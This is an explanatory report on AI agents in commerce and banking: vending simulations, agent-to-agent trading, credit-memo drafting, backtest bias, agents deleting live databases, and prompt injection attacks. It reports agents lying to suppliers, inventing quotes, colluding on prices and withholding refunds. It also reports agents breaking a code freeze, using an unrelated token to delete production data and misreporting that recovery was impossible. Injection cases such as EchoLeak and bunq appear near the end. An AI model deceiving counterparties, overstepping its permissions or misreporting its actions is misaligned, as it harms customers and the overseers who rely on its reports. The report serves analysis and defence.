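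Claude Opus 4.6 took this instruction too far. According to Claude World, it obtained a 40 percent discount by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, while it was also buying elsewhere. It listed not paying refunds among the year's successful strategies. Inc. reports that it cited cheaper quotes from other distributors, which Andon Labs says it had made up. In the competitive version, Futurism reports, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it directed rivals to expensive suppliers.

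Andon Labs found similar conduct in Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier lies in the next model, Opus 4.8, though it still joined price cartels. Opus 4.8 was also a worse trader than Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high.

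This is only weak evidence that an honest agent has to be gullible. Andon Labs attributes part of the decline to memory. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at the same setting, so its context window filled more often. Each time, the system had to compress the history into a summary, which lost details. With less reasoning, Opus 4.8 earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

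The improvement in conduct didn't last either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 again lied to a supplier about a competing quote. In the company's other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5's written reasoning is clearer evidence. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

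In the newest of these results, from the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench record with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). By comparison, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2. Opus 5 also invented supplier bids and broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

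Over six competitive runs, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, paid $655 and still won, so refusing refunds was not necessary to win, at least in this simulation. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. It was right about the penalty, because the simulation's channel for complaints to management sent the same automatic reply to every message, and nobody acted on any of them.

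These results don't predict how often the same models would cheat a real supplier. The agents may have treated the task as a game in which bluffing is normal, since they were told to do whatever it takes and often recognised that they were in a simulation. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, since different models in the same competition behaved so differently. A company also creates a fairly similar situation when it gives a purchasing agent a savings target and no rule against inventing quotes. TechRepublic recommends writing such limits into the agent's operating instructions, because an agent can't follow a policy document it never sees.

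### Agents on both sides of a bargain

Anthropic has also let agents trade real goods with each other. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which agents represented 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, and no human approved a deal before it became final. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

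Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Employees didn't know about this difference until the end.

The smaller model, Haiku, got worse deals than Opus. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

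The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models, rating the fairness of the deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku.

No alarm will detect this loss for a company, because an agent that pays 12 percent too much still delivers the right goods from an approved seller, and a signed mandate permits any price below the limit. To find it, the company would have to compare its prices with those of other buyers, or give two agents the same purchase and see which gets the lower price. Companies can't assume they would lose the same percentage, since Anthropic's volunteers were trading used belongings with colleagues, and most suppliers have price lists.

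A buyer's agent can also choose badly before it starts negotiating. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents look for businesses and negotiate with the businesses' agents. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search showed them suitable businesses, but results became much worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. A supplier that learns this has good reason to spend money on replying faster.

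### What carries over to other companies

Anthropic's employees and the journalists were trying to break the shop, mostly for fun. Ordinary customers rarely do, so the shops probably gave away more than they would have if they had served the general public. But a company that lets an agent waive fees or issue refunds will attract people who exploit such systems for a living, and they won't stop after a few months. The agents also made some of their worst decisions when nobody was trying to trick them, as when Claudius turned down an $85 profit on six cans of Irn-Bru.

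An agent that can promise $50,000 of credit while running a shop from an office refrigerator has no useful sense of scale, and a larger budget wouldn't give it one. The real losses stayed small because people made the purchases. A company loses this protection when the agent's words are enough to commit it, for example when the agent promises a refund in writing or agrees to a supplier's terms.

By the end of 2025, newer models with better tools had mostly stopped selling below cost and promising impossible delivery dates. Anthropic's second report mentions no further episode in which Claudius claimed to be human, although one agent in Project Deal told another that it had been busy moving into a new home. Agents made fewer of these mistakes when they were shown relevant facts, such as the cost of an item, at the moment of decision.

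Agents kept accepting claims about authority that they had no means of checking, and a better model can't fully solve this. Even a perceptive clerk would have to ask someone whether a board resolution is real, because the text alone isn't enough to tell. Resistance to fraud also didn't improve steadily. Opus 4.8, for example, sent money to false wholesalers. A company that upgrades its model should repeat its fraud tests, even if the new model is better at most other things. The agents' dishonesty towards suppliers and customers is a separate problem that became prominent as the models got better at business.

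Memory over several weeks remains unreliable too. Andon Labs has since opened a real shop in San Francisco, where an AI manager called Luna oversees human employees. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own written policy and needed a reminder before it acted. A month later, a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers and a business that was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A simple program that compared each arrival with the written policy could have warned the worker after the first few late shifts. That would have been fairer than applying the policy only after someone reminded Luna of it.

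## Drafting credit, investment and management decisions

Claudius set prices and promised credit by itself, but many agents in banks have less authority. They collect facts and write a recommendation, and an employee decides. Such an agent ranks low on any scale of what it can do, but it can still determine the outcome if the employee rarely departs from its recommendation.

### What the agents prepare and what people see

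DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia, uses agents to draft credit memos, in which relationship managers ask the bank to approve loans to the corporate clients they look after. According to The Business Times, managers used to read market reports, annual reports and financial statements and meet the client to judge whether the company was creditworthy and how much to lend. A chain of 70 to 80 agents now gathers most of this material and writes a draft.

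After a pilot with 150 employees, DBS began giving the system to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers in August 2026. According to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, the bank says that memos and related work can take up to 40 percent of a relationship manager's time, and it wants to cut this by at least 30 percent. A 30 percent cut would save a manager who spends 16 hours a week on this work about five hours, leaving eleven. The cut is only a target, but it suggests that DBS expects its managers to do more than approve memos.

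The Swiss bank UBS uses agents that search advisers' meeting notes, client accounts and emails for things that need attention, such as an annuity about to mature. They produce thousands of alerts a day. Once an adviser approves a transaction, the agents can execute the trade or transfer the money, as Almazora reports.

JPMorgan's strategists tested eight agents that divide money between stocks and bonds. Each agent classifies the market as being in one of four regimes: "Goldilocks" (steady growth with low inflation), reflation, stagflation or risk-off (when investors move to safe assets). It changes the allocation to suit the regime. The strategists compared the results with a 60/40 portfolio, which always holds 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds.

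| System | What the agent selects | What the person sees | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS credit memos | Facts from company reports, news and internal notes | A draft in a fixed format, which the manager can question by chat | A credit manager makes the final decision, and the agents have no published role after that |
| UBS alerts | The events in a client's affairs that deserve attention | An alert, for example about a maturing annuity | The agents can execute the trade or transfer |
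| JPMorgan allocation | The market regime and the mix of stocks and bonds | A simulated allocation and its past performance | Nothing, because the test used historical data and no client's money |

On Hsu and colleagues' scale, the DBS system is close to T0 and the UBS system is at T2. Morgan Stanley sets a similar limit. Its head of AI for wealth management told reporters that people will always oversee the agents and that the agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions.

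In Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*, Nimish Panchmatia, DBS's chief data and transformation officer, explains why the bank stops there. He estimates that the agents' capabilities are improving five times as fast as the means of controlling them, and he worries that an agent will take the easiest path. For example, an agent told to use only one of the two databases it can access may later find that using both gives a faster answer. DBS has not seen this happen in its own systems. It limits the number of steps in a chain, checks the work between stages and halts the process if an agent deviates.

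### How a draft shapes the decision

Suppose a shipping company asks a bank for a $20 million loan. A note on page 97 of its 120-page annual report says that one customer provides 60 percent of its revenue under a contract that ends next spring. An agent drafts a recommendation to lend the full amount, describing the company's fleet, debts and competitors but leaving out the note.

The manager makes the decision, but the agent has chosen the facts, the options and the default. She has no reason to look for a note that the draft doesn't mention. The draft compares a five-year loan with a seven-year loan, so the discussion is about the term and not about whether to ask for collateral. She also has to explain her reasons if she wants to lend only $12 million, but not if she accepts the draft's $20 million.

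She also has less time than before. Reading the annual report used to be much of the work on a memo, and a manager might have come across page 97 while doing it. At DBS, managers can ask the system to justify its conclusions and produce evidence. These answers, like the source references in Goldman's client files, help more with checking what the draft contains than with finding what it leaves out.

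When one agent omits something, the agents after it also miss it, as happened with the missing owner in the tile importer's file. Han shows mathematically that later agents, however capable, can't recover information about a case that an earlier one has discarded unless they can go back to the source. A check between stages should therefore compare each summary with the original document, not only with the next summary.

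People overlook notes deep in long documents too, especially late in the day. Panchmatia says the agents have also made useful suggestions that weren't obvious to staff, such as pointing out what a client's competitors were doing in other countries. DBS could settle which effect is larger by having experienced credit officers prepare some memos from scratch and comparing what the officers and the agents left out, but it has published no such comparison.

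Selection matters even more with alerts, because a UBS adviser can judge the alerts that arrive but can't see which clients should have had one and didn't. An alert may also be correct but incomplete. If a client's annuity matures in May and she has told a colleague that she wants to buy a house in June, following an alert that only suggests reinvesting the money could lock it up when she needs it. The agents can carry out the trade as soon as the adviser approves it, so there may be little time to reconsider.

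Internal management decisions raise the same problem with even fewer controls. DBS is trying out agents that collect interest rates from several sources, including competing banks, for the analysts who set deposit and mortgage rates. It classes these as team agents, which employees may build themselves because the agents have no access to the bank's production systems. An agent's level of access is a reasonable guide to the damage it can do directly, but not to how much its advice matters. If a summary misstates a competitor's rate, the error could affect the price of every new mortgage.

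Hsu and colleagues class drafts and recommendations as fully reversible. Anyone can delete the text, but the consequences of a decision based on it are harder to reverse if, for example, a company doesn't get its loan in time to pay its staff.

### Experiments with reviewers

Banks rely on the reviewer to catch such errors, but experiments on how well people do this are discouraging. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. He gave some of them AI recommendations and randomly varied the quality of the AI. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

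A bank that improves its drafting agent would have to test the agent and the reviewer together, because the agent can score higher on its own without final decisions improving.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI help or when the system had no racial preference. But when the system favoured one group, they followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

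Three changes to the review have improved results.

**Deciding before seeing the recommendation** helped people resist bad advice in an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*. The 199 participants replaced ingredients in meals to make them healthier, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. People followed bad advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a bank that chooses its review screen by staff preference may well pick a less effective one.

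**Seeing the system fail** also helps reviewers check its advice. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser make rare mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. Planting errors, which Hsu and colleagues suggest as a way to measure reviewers' attention, could therefore also increase it.

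**Giving the agent the right part of the work** may matter most. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were largest in decision tasks, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. If this carries over to credit memos, an agent may help a manager write the memo but lead to a worse lending decision than the better of the two would make alone.

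A bank could combine these findings with little extra work. Before the system releases its draft, the manager would spend ten minutes on the financial statements and write down the most she would lend and her main worry. If the draft recommends lending much more than that or doesn't mention the worry, a second person would review the case. Advisers can't do this for thousands of alerts a day, but they could do it for large transfers, which are hard to undo.

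None of these experiments followed bank employees for months, and habits may form over that time. Still, the results give little reason to assume that the person who signs off at the end will catch what the agent missed.

### Whether the agent's record can replace the review

A bank with little faith in its reviewers might rely on the agent's past performance instead, and JPMorgan's test seems to offer such a record. In a simulation covering about twenty years, all eight agents beat the 60/40 portfolio after adjusting for risk, and the best one earned 0.7 percentage points more a year with smaller swings in value. All eight also beat the bank's own rules-based model, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests*.

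The agents run on language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were trained on text written during and after those twenty years. A model that has to decide how to invest in September 2008 may have been trained on hundreds of accounts of the crash that followed. This problem is called **look-ahead bias**, because the test gives the model information that nobody had at the time. Hiding later prices from the agent doesn't solve it, because the information is already in the model. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reports that the bank's researchers couldn't rule out that the agents had in effect cheated.

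A little cheating could produce this result. An extra 0.7 percentage points a year adds up to about 14 percent more money after twenty years. In 2008, large American stocks lost 37 percent and high-quality bonds gained about 5 percent, so a 60/40 portfolio lost about 20 percent. An investor with only 20 percent in stocks that year would have lost about 3 percent and finished the year with 21 percent more than the 60/40 investor. An agent that remembered just this crash could have earned the whole advantage from it. The size of the gain therefore can't show whether JPMorgan's agents did so.

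The agreement among the eight agents is also weaker evidence than it looks. If they were trained on much the same text, their answers may all reflect the same crash described in it. The 0.7-point figure comes from the best of the eight agents, so it reflects luck as well as skill.

The strategists themselves wrote that they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent". 李's Chinese account of the note, *AI基金经理更厉害？*, reports that they also warned investors against assuming that an agent is itself a source of expertise.

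Researchers have found several ways to detect look-ahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that the training text often contains both a piece of news and later articles about how the market reacted, so the model learns the event together with its outcome. The paper's test gives the model a company and a date but no news or figures. If the model still leans towards predicting a rise or a fall, that leaning must come from its training.

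Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, searched for a prompt that brings out what a model remembers about past prices, then reduced the influence of those memories on its answers. They tested five fairly small models on the shares of five very large companies. In the model with the largest change, average simulated returns fell by 67 percent for the years covered by its training. Results for 2025, which the models hadn't seen, barely changed for the three larger models. This suggests that much of the lost return came from memory, since a loss of skill would also have hurt the 2025 results.

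*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, reports that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work, but training it only on text from before the test period does. The survey also shows that the size of the bias depends on the task. In one study, a model's general knowledge of a company distracted it more than knowledge of the future helped it. An old backtest therefore doesn't always overstate a model's performance, but a bank can't tell how far off it is without checking.

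### What a fair test needs

The simplest fair test is to fix the model and its instructions and let the agent make decisions in real time, but this is very slow for an allocation agent. If its yearly result typically differs from that of the 60/40 portfolio by 4 percentage points in either direction, it would take about 130 years to distinguish an advantage of 0.7 points from luck by the usual statistical standard. Even if the typical difference were only 2 points, it would take more than 30 years, and no bank will use the same model for that long.

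One solution is to build models that don't know the future. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models trained from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before a set date. To check for later text in the training data, the researchers measured how well a model predicted text from different years. The predictions of a model with a 2020 cutoff became steadily worse after that year. The researchers also split forecasts from models that had seen later text into the part a properly dated model would have produced and the remainder. In one model, a typical difference in the remainder was associated with returns 0.40 percentage points higher, but another model showed no such effect. Dated models allow a bank to use old data again, but a model trained on so little text may be much less capable than the one the bank wants to use.

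Another solution is to test many decisions at once. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Levy, 2026) measures how well AI systems explain share price movements around earnings announcements, using only information available at the time. Because many companies report every quarter, results accumulate quickly. The best systems explained almost 20 percent of the variation in returns, compared with 8 percent for standard methods. This is progress, but an allocation agent has to predict price movements, which is harder than explaining them as they happen.

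Koijen and Levy also point out that a successful method may stop working once many investors use it, because prices adjust. If they all use similar agents, they may also sell at the same time and deepen a crash. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) argues that this danger depends more on how similar the agents are and how directly their output leads to trades than on how clever they are. Gong expects banks to use the agents mainly as supervised assistants for now, which leaves room for people to disagree with them.

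### Why more authority requires more evidence

A bank will sometimes have to justify a single decision made by an agent, even if the agent has an excellent record. A client who lost money on a trade, or a company that didn't get a loan, won't be satisfied with the agent's average performance. Han defines the **verifiability gap** as the evidence the bank needs to justify the decision minus the evidence it has kept, or zero if it has kept enough.

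A bank needs more evidence to explain an agent's decisions as the agent gains authority, so its evidence can become insufficient even if the model doesn't change. When an agent refuses a loan by itself, there is no credit officer to ask, so the bank has to show which facts and rules led to the refusal and reconstruct how the agent applied them. A bank with a fair and accurate system could still be unable to do this for a particular applicant.

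Han tested how well such decisions can be reconstructed, using 32 invented cases about credit, trading, money laundering and portfolios. He gave them to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The first two releases' verdicts matched in every case. The third changed the usual verdict in 3 of the 32, always to a more cautious one, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The fourth also differed from the original verdicts, but in other cases. The new verdicts may have been better, but a bank couldn't have used the new model to justify the original verdicts.

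The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the release. Han gave the same 32 cases to a small model working alone and to a chain of ten agents that all used this model. He removed the randomness from the model's output, so each arrangement's verdicts were repeatable, but the two arrangements agreed on only 16 cases. A bank that adds a few agents to its chain may therefore be changing its lending policy without a vote by its credit committee.

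Consistency can also be misleading. With randomness allowed, a chain of forty agents gave more consistent verdicts than a chain of five, but it had largely stopped distinguishing between cases and recommended escalating all eight money-laundering cases. Han saw a similar loss with a much more capable commercial model. DBS's chain has checks between stages and a person at the end, so these results don't predict how it behaves. They do suggest testing the chain with some companies that clearly deserve a loan and some that clearly don't, to see whether the memos differ enough.

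Han describes three ways to close the gap. A bank can keep every document, tool result and handoff between agents, preserve the exact model and settings, or give the agent less authority. Banks can keep the records themselves, but preserving a hosted model and its settings depends on the vendor. When Han tried to fix the randomness setting on a newer Claude model, the service rejected the request because Anthropic had withdrawn that option. DBS's chat function doesn't close the gap either, because the justification it writes may not be the actual reason for the recommendation.

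### When the recommendation is legally the decision

Under European law, a recommendation's influence on the outcome matters as well as who signs. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender received a woman's score and refused her a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

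In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The judges were also concerned about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could ask the lender for an explanation it didn't have, while the credit bureau that had the explanation wouldn't have to provide it.

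EU data protection law forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law permits them or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision relies on a contract or the person's agreement, the person can demand that a human reconsider it. In February 2025, in a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the company must also explain clearly which data it used and how.

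A bank therefore can't assume that these rules exempt an agent that only makes recommendations. If the log shows that loan officers refuse nearly every applicant the agent advises against, a court may well treat the advice as the decision. Good advice won't necessarily help the bank's case, because the rule concerns how much the bank relied on it. The rules protect people, not companies, so they don't cover DBS's typical corporate borrower, but they could apply to a self-employed plumber.

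In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to a consumer to give the specific main reasons or tell the consumer that she can ask for them. Citing an internal policy or a low score isn't enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, even when it used complicated software. Small businesses have similar rights, while a larger business gets written reasons only if it asks.

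A bank that refuses a loan on a language model's advice may not know the actual reasons for the refusal. Suppose a bakery applies for a loan, and the agent's memo advises against it because of high debts, a short credit history and falling sales. If a loan officer studies the accounts and refuses because of the debts, the bank can truthfully give that reason. If she accepts the memo without checking, the bank would have to give the reasons that actually led the agent to its recommendation. The memo lists three plausible ones, but the model might have written the same memo because of something else, such as the bakery's address.

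The bank can avoid this by basing the refusal on a rule that people can read. The agent would find the income and debt payments in the bakery's accounts, and ordinary code would calculate whether the income covers the payments by a required margin. If it doesn't, the bank can tell the baker which figure was too low and by how much, and she can check it against her own books.

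## Incidents in which agents misused access they had been given

An agent that drafts credit memos can't delete a bank's loan records without a login that allows it to. Programmers often give their agents much wider access, and since 2025 several agents have used it to delete live systems that nobody had asked them to touch. Researchers have also shown that text from a stranger can make an office or banking assistant act against its user's interests. Payment and onboarding agents also get their access through logins and keys, so they could fail in the same ways.

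### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit is a service that lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, used it to build an app around a database of executives and companies. According to his posts, as reported in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he complained on July 18 that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and then found that it had deleted his database.

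Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. By SaaStr's count, he warned it eleven times in capital letters. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it, so it didn't need to find a password to break the freeze. When its queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records on executives and about as many company profiles.

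When asked about the deletion afterwards, the agent called it "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had panicked (Fortune, 2025). It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. On July 19 he tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data.

The Stack is less sympathetic to Lemkin. It points out that he never published his exact prompts and that Replit's introductory guide described the rollback. Without the prompts, outsiders can't check exactly what he told the agent. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible".

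Within days, Replit began to separate test databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the live database take effect only when the user publishes the app and approves them. If a user removes a live database by mistake, Replit can recover it for up to seven days afterward.

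Replit also announced a planning mode that limits the agent to chat. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a code freeze. On July 20 Lemkin had asked for another freeze, and the agent broke it almost immediately. The separate databases protect the live data even when the agent ignores a freeze.

### PocketOS and a key that opened everything

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account of the incident, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, on April 24, 2026. He had been using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that some login details didn't match.

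The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway a single request, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know it could also delete disks. He complains that all Railway tokens allow everything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies that the company also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment, such as staging, but admits that it didn't make the choice obvious.

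A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion of the database. But Crane needed a token to manage the web addresses of a live service, and one for the live environment could probably still have deleted the live disk. The tokens that Abdelwahab lists limit where a program can act but not what it can do there, so Crane's wish for tokens limited to particular operations is reasonable.

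According to its own account afterwards, the agent also had a written instruction never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, but the agent had deleted a disk through Railway's own interface. Most people would understand that the rule was meant to prevent this too, but its wording covered only git commands, so the model had to infer the broader purpose.

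On Saturday morning, car rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the lost data by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps other copies off-site in case of disaster.

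Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that it now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested by programs. People who deleted a disk by hand on Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds. The company knew about the difference. In the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asks for help with a disk deleted on April 13, and an employee replies that deletions requested by programs are immediate and permanent.

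### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane presents the agent's explanation as a written confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked the disk or Railway's documentation. This fits the sequence of events, but a fluent explanation, like the rationale in an agent's log, may not give the actual reason. Replit's agent was just as fluent when it wrongly said that recovery was impossible.

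A company should therefore investigate as if the agent had written nothing. Railway's record of the request can show which token the agent used, which disk it named and when. After a deletion, the company should also try every recovery method before accepting an agent's claim that the data can't be recovered.

### Amazon's reply about Kiro

Vendors often blame such incidents on the access the AI was given, not on the AI itself. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption the previous December to a system that Amazon's cloud customers use to examine their costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

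Amazon calls this user error. In its statement, the company blames a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions that was too broad, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also says that the interruption affected one service in one region and that no customer asked about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro normally requests authorisation before it acts, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

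Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the interruption, whether a person or an AI tool was acting. Consistent with this, it now requires a second person to review access to live systems. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody had required the usual second approval.

Amazon also claimed that the AI's involvement was a coincidence, but that doesn't follow. Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made the same error, an agent made it. Testing Amazon's claim would require knowing how often people and agents with the same permissions make destructive changes. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

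Even if agents are as reliable as engineers, or more so, they can make more destructive mistakes because they do more work. Suppose engineers make one destructive mistake in 100,000 changes and an agent makes one in 200,000. If the agent makes ten times as many changes, it will make five times as many destructive mistakes as the engineers.

Companies also give engineers broad permissions partly because they expect engineers to hesitate. An engineer will usually ask a colleague before deleting a live system, and few would search unrelated files for a key that lets them do it. Abdelwahab argues that agents lack this hesitation and are often wrong about which system is live. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, and Amazon, which sells one, has an interest in blaming the permissions. But both companies responded by changing what their systems allow rather than relying on telling agents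 to be more careful.

### Why a written instruction is not a limit

A written rule against deleting data makes a deletion less likely but can't rule it out, because the model may misread the rule, lose track of it in a long session or treat the case as an exception.

Software outside the model enforces an agent's permissions. If the agent's login can't delete disks, the software blocks the attempt, whatever the agent's reasons. Crane drew the same conclusion from his own loss, calling the instructions in an agent's system prompt "advisory, not enforcing".

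Companies can mistake a setting for a real limit because vendors describe some settings as limits. Cursor's Plan Mode, for example, is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran further commands. A Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its restrictions. The only way to find out whether a setting is a real limit is to have the agent attempt a forbidden action on a test system.

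Permissions can't prevent an agent from badly using the access it needs. An agent that cleans up old test disks must be able to delete disks, and it may delete the wrong one. Such deletions should require approval that the agent can't give itself.

### When a stranger's text directs the assistant

Nobody was trying to cause harm in the Replit, PocketOS or Amazon incidents. Prompt injection involves an attacker who has no access to the company's systems but can send text to an agent that does.

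Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in it, later named EchoLeak. A single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several defences, including Microsoft's own classifier for injected instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals had used it.

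The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that an assistant is vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". The attacker's text can instruct the assistant to find data that the attacker can't access and send it to them. This theft is impossible if the assistant has no access to private data or no way to send it out. But an email assistant is useful because it reads strangers' messages, has access to company information and can reply.

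Similar flaws have surfaced since EchoLeak was fixed. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce that let outsiders extract company data through public forms. In August 2026, Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw, which involved a manipulated link, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

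*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent two cents to a customer's account and put their own text in the payment description. When the customer then asked the assistant about recent transactions, it displayed a false request to log in again. A real customer would have seen this message inside the bank's app, possibly alongside details of genuine payments.

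Bunq already had filters against injected instructions, but the text looked like ordinary payment data. The testers discussed remedies with the bank, including giving the model fewer fields to read, separating data from instructions and restricting links in its answers. They later confirmed that the bank's fix worked. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents and so benefits from their conclusion that filters aren't enough. But EchoLeak supports the same conclusion, because that attack also got past a filter.

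Criminals have begun trying to trick agents into making payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. There is little evidence of large losses. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (Darktrace, 2026) counted only a handful of confirmed victims as of May. The number may be low partly because few agents can yet make payments on their own, and some victims may not know why their data leaked.

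### How often injected instructions succeed

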